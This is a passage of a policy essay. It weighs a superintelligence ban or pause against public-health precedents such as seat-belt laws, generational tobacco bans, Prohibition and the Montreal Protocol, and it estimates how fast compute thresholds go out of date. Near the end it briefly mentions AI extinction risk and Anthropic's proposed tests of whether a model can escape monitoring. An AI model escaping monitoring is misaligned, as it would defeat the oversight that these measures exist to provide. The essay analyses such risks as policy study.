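Angus Dawson doubts that the ladder ranks even intrusiveness correctly. In *Snakes and Ladders* (2016), he asks why a cycle lane, which gives people a new option, is on a higher rung than a leaflet, and why taxing tobacco should be worse than paying smokers to quit. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) proposes a ladder with two sides, since some interventions increase people's autonomy. The AI column has similar problems. A 60-day waiting period is on a higher rung than liability, even though losing a lawsuit could bankrupt a company that would barely notice the wait.

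Dawson also contrasts two versions of the rule that governments should choose the least restrictive policy. The health lawyer Larry Gostin would have officials choose the least intrusive of the measures that best achieve their goal. The ethicist Ross Upshur would let them use more coercive methods only when less coercive ones have failed. Upshur's version works for obesity, where a government can try food labels and move on to a tax if they don't help. For superintelligence, it could mean waiting for a catastrophe to show that the standards were too weak. Smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, might give enough warning, but nobody can count on that. Gostin's version lets lawmakers start with strict measures if they have good reason to think milder ones would fail.

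### Whether liberty should come first

These arguments about the ladder belong to a wider dispute over whether public health should start from Mill's harm principle. Radoilska (2009), in *Public Health Ethics and Liberalism*, argues that it should. The Nuffield Council had suggested that smoking and heavy drinking are often not free choices, partly because they are more common among disadvantaged people. Radoilska replies that a habit can be common in a group without anyone having imposed it. If common habits were unfree, people would choose freely only when they chose something unusual for their background.

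Radoilska thinks the underlying mistake is to treat health as more important than everything else. Health matters largely because of what it allows people to do, so it can be reasonable to risk it for those things. Neglecting your own health may be imprudent, but it isn't a wrong that the state should correct. To reduce binge drinking, Radoilska would rather governments pay for libraries, sports facilities and cultural events than raise the price of alcohol.

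This is a good argument about drinking but a weaker one about extinction, because extinction would end every project that health makes possible. Radoilska accepts that people may reasonably put health first when it is under grave threat. A narrow harm principle would also allow a ban that protects people who never agreed to the danger. Still, her argument gives some support to a dying patient who wants to gamble on superintelligence, because he would risk the little time he has left for a chance to do much more.

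Critics of the harm principle disagree about what should replace it. Bruce Jennings would reinterpret liberty in more communal terms, while Dawson would end its privileged status. James Wilson argues that people have a right to public health, and that a measure this right requires is either not paternalistic or not wrong. Michael Da Silva, in Parry and colleagues' collection, doubts that this answers the charge of paternalism. He seems right, since a patient with a right to treatment may still refuse it. Wilson's argument is more convincing for superintelligence, because nobody can give up their own protection from it without giving up their neighbours'.

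*A broader liberty* (2009) openly defends hard paternalism for measures that save many lives without significantly burdening anyone's liberty. In *Individual liberty in public health*, Grill takes a more moderate position. He values liberty but denies that it always overrides other values, however much is at stake.

Grill uses seat belts to argue against treating liberty as a trump. If drivers know so little about crashes that their choice to go without a belt isn't really voluntary, the thousands of lives that a seat belt law would save are a very strong reason for it. If drivers then learn just enough to make the choice voluntary, and liberty is a trump, those lives count for nothing, and the law goes from overwhelmingly justified to overwhelmingly unjustified. Grill also points out that everyone weighs the liberty of 15-year-olds against their safety, and he sees no reason to stop weighing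 the two once people reach a certain level of competence.

If Grill is right, the case for pausing superintelligence for people's own good would weaken gradually as they came to understand the risk. Grill adds that weighing values openly makes officials say how many lives they expect to save and how much they would restrict freedom to do so. Officials can often do this for road safety.

### Seat belts and motorcycle helmets

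Britain made seat belts compulsory for drivers and front-seat passengers in January 1983, and the proportion who wore them rose from about 40% to over 90%. In 1986 the statisticians Andrew Harvey and James Durbin estimated that the law had reduced deaths and serious injuries by 23% among drivers and 30% among front-seat passengers. They also found that deaths had risen among pedestrians and cyclists. Some critics concluded that drivers with belts felt safer and took more risks, which would mean the law had moved part of the danger onto third parties. Other researchers dispute this.

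In 2000, Florida relaxed its motorcycle helmet law to let riders aged 21 and over go without a helmet if they had $10,000 of medical insurance. Within two years, only about half of all riders were wearing one. Sergey Kyrychenko and Anne McCartt (2006) compared the two years before the change with the two years after it and found that deaths per 1,000 motorcyclists involved in crashes rose from about 31 to about 39. They estimated that keeping the old law would have prevented 117 deaths.

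In July 1984, the month New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts, a Gallup poll found that 65% of Americans opposed such laws. Two decades later, government surveys found nearly nine in ten in favour. Dworkin compared paternalism to a parent's bet that a child will later see the point of a restriction, and most Americans seem to have come to see the point of seat belt laws.

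In 1975, 47 states required every motorcyclist to wear a helmet, largely because the federal government could withhold money from states that didn't. Congress removed that penalty in 1976, and fewer than 20 states have such a law today.

Later approval of a restriction is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because people get used to restrictions. A ban on superintelligence might become popular just because a generation had grown up without the technology. Approval after superintelligence was launched would be even less reliable, because anyone it had killed could not be polled.

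### Generational tobacco bans

A generational tobacco ban stops shops from ever selling tobacco to people born after a certain date, so the minimum age for buying it rises by a year every year. The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, since updated). Shops that break the law and adults who buy tobacco for someone covered by the ban can face fines or prosecution. Adults can still buy vapes.

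The NHS attributes about 75,000 deaths a year in the UK to smoking. *New year, new smokefree future*, a press release from the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, cites an estimate that the ban will prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. That averages only about 2,100 a year, partly because smoking usually kills people decades after they start.

Supporters mainly argue that addiction removes choice. In the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026), England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, says cigarettes "take choice away", and the government reports that three-quarters of smokers say they wish they had never started. The NHS says about 83% of smokers start in their teens.

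This is a good soft paternalist argument for protecting teenagers, but shops already couldn't sell tobacco to anyone under 18, so the new law restricts adults. Stopping an 18-year-old who underestimates addiction may be soft paternalism, but in 2049 the same law will stop a well-informed man of 40 from buying a cigar, and doing that for his own good is hard paternalism. The ban also treats adults unequally, because people born a day apart can have different rights for the rest of their lives.

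New Zealand passed a generational ban in December 2022, with the same birth-date cutoff as the British one. A new coalition government repealed it in February 2024, before the ban on sales began. The law would also have closed about nine in ten tobacco outlets and removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes. Ministers argued that it would encourage a black market and make the remaining shops targets for robbery, and the finance minister said the tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. Opponents replied that repeal would lead to more deaths, especially among Māori, who smoke at much higher rates than other New Zealanders.

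The Maldives enacted its own ban in May 2025, as the University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act* notes. It forbids people born on or after 1 January 2007 to buy or use tobacco. The government had also doubled import duties on cigarettes, and the Maldives Independent's *Tobacco U-turn, market dispute and overpaid bonuses* (2026) reports that the rise fuelled a large black market. In July 2026 the government cut the duties, which should halve the price of a pack from about 250 rufiyaa to 125, according to Hameed's *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn* (2026). President Mohamed Muizzu denied reversing course and said that smokers were turning to more harmful products.

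A ban on superintelligence would resemble a generational tobacco ban in that nobody would have to give up something they already use. The British law also leaves smokers a less harmful substitute. A narrow ban on superintelligence would similarly leave people today's AI, but the American bill's "precursor" clause could take that away too.

In Parry and colleagues' collection, the lawyer John Coggon asks why it should be acceptable to eliminate smoking over 30 years if banning it overnight would be wrong. He accepts that a gradual approach can avoid practical harms, but thinks a government should defend its whole plan, not just each step. Likewise, audits, waiting periods and approval rules for AI may each look modest, but if together they would permanently prevent superintelligence, legislators should defend them as a ban.

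### A risk that nobody can count or divide

Tobacco and seat belt laws are based on evidence of deaths that have already happened, and officials can check afterwards whether fewer people die. Limits on AI meant to prevent human extinction can't be based on such evidence, because no human extinction has ever happened. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends a precautionary approach, in which governments may act before the science is certain but must revise their assessment of the risk as evidence arrives. This approach supports a pause with regular reviews better than a permanent ban.

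A restriction that lowers extinction risk can avoid Rose's paradox by offering a lot to each person as well as to the population. Suppose it reduces the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. That saves 80 million lives on average and lowers each person's risk by 1 in 100, five times the benefit of wearing a seat belt for 50 years in the earlier example. A healthy person who believes these figures has a strong selfish reason to want the restriction.

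But nobody would be able to see the benefit of the AI restriction, whereas accident records would show the effect of the seat belt law in the example, which saves close to 2,000 people every year. There is a 90% chance that no AI catastrophe would have happened anyway, a 9% chance that one happens despite the restriction, and a 1% chance that the restriction saves everybody. Even in that last case, people would see only that nothing had happened, and might conclude that the restriction had been pointless.

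Comparing places would reveal little about the effects of a ban on superintelligence. Researchers could learn from Florida's helmet law because it affected riders there. A country that bans superintelligence is still exposed to a launch elsewhere, so its survival is no evidence that its ban works. A country also can't try out the opposite policy. New Zealand could have allowed tobacco sales for another decade, counted the deaths and changed its policy, but a country that permitted a fatal launch would have no chance to learn from it.

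### Approving products before sale

Supporters of limits on AI can reply that governments already restrict medicines before anyone has shown that they are harmful. In 1937 a drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. A regulator can now refuse a new drug that has never hurt anybody, because the manufacturer has to show that it is safe and effective.

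This is a good reply to the claim that a government must wait for AI to kill people before restricting it. But Congress had at least seen the harm other untested drugs could do. Drug companies can also test a medicine in stages, first on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds, then on thousands. An AI company can test weaker systems, or test a powerful one in isolation, but it can't release a superintelligence to a few dozen volunteers to find out whether it would kill everyone.

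Medicines approval is a better precedent for some AI proposals than for others. The American bill's pause, followed by government review of new models, is fairly similar to it. A permanent ban is more like a medicines agency that is never allowed to approve anything.

Requiring approval for drugs can also lead to deaths. A regulator that approves a dangerous drug will face a scandal, but patients who die waiting for a good one may never know it would have saved them. An AI regulator would have the same reason to be too cautious, and if Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine, a very large number of people could die because of the delay.

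Since 2018, American law has made an exception for some of these patients. People with life-threatening illnesses who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial may try certain drugs that have passed only the first stage of testing. Congress could allow this because an experimental drug mainly endangers the person who takes it. A similar exception for a dying patient who wanted superintelligence wouldn't be possible, because launching it would expose everyone else to the risk.

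## What alcohol prohibition and drug bans show about protective bans

Approval rules for medicines work largely because drug companies obey them. The companies have factories that inspectors can visit and a legal business to lose. Bootleggers and heroin dealers have neither, so a government that bans alcohol or drugs has to hunt for the people who break the law. The results of those bans are evidence on whether force can protect a population when some of its members don't want protection.

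### The American ban on alcohol

In January 1920 the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution made it illegal to make, sell, transport, import or export "intoxicating liquors" for drinking, though drinking them stayed legal. Congress defined "intoxicating" as anything over 0.5% alcohol, which surprised supporters who had expected to keep beer. Doctors could still prescribe whiskey, and churches and synagogues could still use wine. The ban was partly paternalistic, but many campaigners mainly wanted to protect drinkers' wives and children from violence and poverty, an aim the harm principle covers.

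Few laws have had stronger democratic support than Prohibition. Both houses of Congress passed the Eighteenth Amendment by two-thirds majorities in 1917, and 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified it. But its supporters underestimated what enforcement would take. The federal government started with about 1,500 agents nationwide. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, and Maryland never passed one. After 1929, the Depression made the jobs and tax revenue from a legal liquor industry much more attractive. The Twenty-first Amendment ended the ban in December 1933, the only time Americans have repealed a constitutional amendment. As a precommitment, Prohibition lasted less than 14 years, even though repeal required the agreement of three-quarters of the states.

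### Whether people drank less

Nobody recorded how much alcohol people drank illegally during Prohibition in the United States, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated it from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime, which drinking affects. They found that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. Consumption hardly changed when alcohol became legal again, and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

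Comparing the years before and after Prohibition mixes its effects with those of everything else that changed around 1920, including wartime limits on brewing. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, tried to separate these influences using state-level death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes. They estimated that the constitutional ban reduced cirrhosis by only about 10–20%, and that earlier state bans had very little effect. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggests this may be because drinkers did not care much about price, the ban made alcohol more attractive by forbidding it, or bootleggers saved so much by evading taxes and regulations that prices barely rose.

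Cirrhosis deaths and drunkenness arrests are imperfect measures of drinking. When people stop drinking, cirrhosis deaths fall almost at once because the liver partly recovers, but heavier drinking takes years to kill. Cirrhosis rates may therefore fail to show much of the rise in drinking during the 1920s. Arrests depend on how strictly the police enforce drunkenness laws, as well as on how much people drink. Prohibition probably reduced drinking, mostly in its first years, but by much less than the initial 70% fall suggests.

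### Deaths during the ban and after repeal

The official US homicide rate rose from about 6.8 per 100,000 people in 1920 to 9.7 in 1933, and then fell. Part of the rise came not from gangsters but from the gradual addition of states with higher homicide rates to the national statistics. The economist Emily Owens (2011) compared states that banned alcohol at different times and attributed the trend mainly to changes in the population.

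Repeal offers a better test, because some places stayed dry after 1933. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that homicide rates fell by about 15% in cities that allowed alcohol again, and deaths from a group of accidents that includes poisoning fell by about 10%. The government had required manufacturers to add toxic chemicals to industrial alcohol, and bootleggers sold it to drinkers anyway. These results differ from Owens's, possibly because state averages combine violent city markets with peaceful rural areas.

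The same three economists found the opposite pattern among babies in a 2021 paper comparing American counties from 1933 to 1939. Infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7% in dry counties next to them. That implies about 27,000 extra infant deaths, presumably in large part because more women drank during pregnancy. These infants were third parties, so their deaths are a reason for restriction that even Mill could accept. The rise in dry counties also shows that a local ban does little to protect people who live next to a place without one.

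### Bihar

In April 2016 the Indian state of Bihar, which has more than 100 million people, banned selling and drinking alcohol. Suman Chakrabarti and colleagues (2024) used national health surveys to compare changes in Bihar with those in neighbouring states. They estimated that the ban led to 2.4 million fewer men drinking daily or weekly and 2.1 million fewer cases of violence against women by their partners. Men may lie to a surveyor about drinking once it is a crime, but that doesn't explain why women reported less violence.

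Bihar's ban also did serious harm. In December 2022 toxic bootleg liquor killed more than 70 people in a single outbreak. Aaditya Dar and Abhilasha Sahay found that other crime rose after the ban, and attributed this to the police time spent enforcing it. Bail applications clogged the courts, and in 2022 the state began to let people caught drinking for the first time off with a fine. The ban seems to have helped many women but harmed drinkers and strained the justice system, which makes it easier to defend as protection from others than as paternalism.

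### Stronger drugs in smaller packages

Enforcement can also change what people consume. The main cost of selling something illegal is avoiding detection, and bulkier goods cost more to hide. About 355 millilitres of beer contains roughly as much alcohol as a 44-millilitre shot of whiskey. If hiding a litre of anything costs a smuggler $2, hiding the beer costs 71 cents and hiding the whiskey costs 9 cents.

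American prices changed in the way this predicts. The economist Mark Thornton, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that under Prohibition the price of beer rose by more than 700% and the price of spirits by only 270%. People drank more spirits than before the ban, according to Thornton, even though the price had more than tripled. (These figures are hard to square with Miron's suggestion that prices barely rose.)

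Fentanyl is a deadlier example. It is about 50 times as strong as heroin, so one kilogram can replace 50 kilograms of heroin. Deaths in the United States involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 3,000 in 2013 to more than 70,000 in 2021. Enforcement is only one cause, since fentanyl is also cheap to make and needs no poppy fields. But a ban makes bulky shipments more expensive to smuggle, which gives suppliers a reason to prefer the stronger drug, and users often can't tell what they are getting.

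### Portugal and Oregon

A government can also ban sales without treating buyers as criminals. In July 2001 Portugal stopped prosecuting people who possessed up to ten days' supply of a drug, and instead sent them to panels that could steer them towards treatment. Selling drugs remained a crime. New HIV infections among people who inject drugs fell from many hundreds a year to a few dozen, but Portugal also expanded treatment at around the same time, so nobody knows how much of the fall came from decriminalisation. Sónia Félix and Pedro Portugal (2017) compared the country with others in Europe and found no sign that decriminalisation had made heroin or cocaine cheaper.

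Oregon's voters decriminalised drug possession in 2020, with 58% in favour. From February 2021, people caught with small amounts faced a $100 fine, which they could avoid by calling a hotline for a health screening. Few called, and the money for treatment arrived late. Noah Spencer (2023) estimated that the policy caused 182 extra overdose deaths in 2021, an increase of 23%. Spruha Joshi and colleagues (2023) found no clear effect, and Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024) found that the apparent effect disappeared once they accounted for the spread of fentanyl, which reached Oregon's drug supply at about the same time.

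Public drug use had also become more visible, and Oregon's legislature made possession a crime again from September 2024. The state may have abandoned decriminalization because of something the policy didn't cause. An AI pause could likewise be abandoned if a recession it didn't cause happened to follow it.

Most AI proposals, like Portugal's law, punish suppliers. But the American superintelligence bill would also ban possessing a system with "precursor" characteristics. If that ban applied to a model someone had already downloaded, the police would have to search for users as well as developers.

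### The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals

Some bans have worked much better. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and useful in refrigerators and spray cans, but scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and later agreed to end it almost completely. Every UN member has joined the treaty. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls, and UN scientists expect ozone over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

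The treaty had several advantages. A few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Buyers wanted CFCs only to keep food cold, and companies soon had substitutes to sell them. Poorer countries got extra time and money to comply. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined.

People still cheated on the CFC ban. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought so many CFCs through Miami that officials ranked them second only to cocaine among illegal imports by value. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. Scientists could trace the emissions because the gas escapes into the air, where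 anyone with the right instruments can measure it, but a secret AI project leaves no such trace there.

### What makes a ban enforceable

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any time, resembles CFCs in some ways and illegal drugs in others.

| | Alcohol | Illegal drugs | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Anyone with sugar and yeast | Many farms and small laboratories | A few large companies | A few leaders, with others close behind |
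| Detection | Hard | Harder as drugs get stronger | Air samples reveal cheating | Easy for large data centres, hard for research |
| Demand | Strong and habitual | Strong, often addictive | For cooling, not for CFCs | Strong among companies, states and patients |
| Substitutes | Poor | Some, such as methadone | Good within a few years | Weaker AI for many uses, but perhaps not for new cures |
| Cost of enforcement | High | Very high | Low | Low at first, then rising |
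| Public support | High, then collapsed | Lasting but uneven | High | High in American polls, but untested |

The number of producers matters even more for superintelligence than for alcohol. If the police stop 95 of every 100 bootleggers, they prevent most of the harm. But if 100 groups try to build superintelligence and each has a 5% chance of evading the ban, the chance that the ban stops all of them is only 0.6%. With three groups, it is 86%. A ban on superintelligence therefore needs to keep the number of capable groups small, and that number depends mainly on how much computing is needed to build it.

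### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Many proposals for enforcing AI limits focus on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because large training runs need large data centres. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training operations F as follows:

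C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times fewer operations to reach the same capability. The central estimates are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about six.

At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 1/6^3 (1/216) as many in three years, or about 4.6 × 10^23. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a good AI chip of 2023, today's training run would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. In three years, the same capability would need about 134 of those chips for 100 days, and they would fit in a single room.

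The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly factor ranged from one to 50, depending on which family of models Ho and colleagues used to estimate k. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for large and small runs, but Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques help large runs much more. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Somebody hiding in a single room might therefore miss much of the gain.

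A ban could also slow the research that makes training cheaper, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a ban removed 99% of research compute and left labour unchanged, progress would slow to 0.01^0.45, or about 13% of its old speed. If AI then did ten times as much research work as before, the speed would recover to about 45%. The table applies these speeds to the sixfold estimate.

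| Assumption | Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed in three years | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | None | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 99% less research compute | 1.25 times | 5 × 10^25 | 15,000 |
| 99% less compute, ten times the labour | 2.2 times | 9 × 10^24 | 2,600 |
| Central estimate | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 134 |
| Highest estimate | 50 times | 8 × 10^20 | Less than 1 |

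Using an older, slower estimate of progress, Carlsmith calculates that a rogue developer with 1% of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in about four and a half years. If progress were sixfold a year, catching up would take about two years and seven months. If the ban also cut research compute by 99%, it would take about 20 years. How long a ban can last therefore depends heavily on whether it restricts research as well as large training runs.

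### Recent models and scarce chips

Current models may already need less compute than regulators assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^26 alone left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

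In the pseudonymous forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal would publish new algorithms openly, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every data centre big enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" models may not include the strongest ones, and guesses that matching those would still take at least 10^26 operations.

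A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators must either raise a fixed threshold over time or cope with a large number of models. But if they raise it while training becomes more efficient, they may exempt models with the capabilities they wanted to control.

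Supporters of compute limits can reply that cheap training runs depend on expensive research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in a single quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, so governments could control the supply of new chips much more easily than the supply of yeast or poppies.

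Chips that companies have already sold are harder to monitor. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use under half of the world's AI compute, so inspectors would have to monitor many other owners too. CNAS, a Washington think tank, forecasts that few companies will be able to afford frontier training, but that the cost of any given capability will fall about 1,000-fold in five years. If that forecast is right, a ban would be easiest to enforce against the first superintelligence and would get harder to enforce every year afterwards.

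Badly chosen limits could also push AI developers towards other risks, much as Prohibition agents pushed drinkers towards whiskey. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But developers can make a model more capable in the second stage, reinforcement learning, without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that three Claude models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may create new safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of a model's capabilities with tests of whether it can escape monitoring and measures of how much AI contributes to building new AI.

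### How a pause can backfire

A pause could also fail in ways that leave people worse off than if nobody had tried. Bostrom lists 14 such failures, some with parallels in earlier bans. Developers might continue in secret or move to less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could shift AI into the military, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Prohibition's exemption for medicinal whiskey similarly turned thousands of doctors into suppliers. Enforcement could require a control apparatus that remains after the danger has passed and makes society more authoritarian. Countries might also come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

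Other items on the list concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. If warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore the next warnings too. A pause would also prolong the danger from existing AI, which better AI might have helped to reduce. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could release years of progress at once. At the sixfold annual rate, the first large model trained after a three-year halt would be 216 times as effective for its size, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between.

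Bostrom also fears that a brief pause on AI could become a permanent ban. That didn't happen when biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They resumed within a few years under safety rules. But in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. The biologists had a way to show that their work was safe enough to continue, and a pause on AI would need one too.

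Carlsmith accepts many of these dangers but still favours restraint. He thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research. The coalition could tighten its compute limits as algorithms improved. He would set safety standards for each new stage of development, so that restrictions didn't all end at once and suddenly release pent-up progress. Expiry dates and several independent oversight bodies could reduce the risk of abuse. But he concedes that to be highly confident that nobody was secretly researching algorithms, the coalition would need surveillance much more frightening than chip inspections.

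Carlsmith also addresses the harm of delay. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's pause would be worth it if it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this is easy to achieve for several years but perhaps not for decades, so he warns against requiring near-certainty of safety before a pause can end.

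On this view, even a leaky ban can be useful, because it only has to hold until safety researchers have made most of the progress they can. American drinkers took several years to get around Prohibition, and a similar delay in AI could be useful too. But it would be much less useful if companies and governments spent those years looking for loopholes instead of working on safety.
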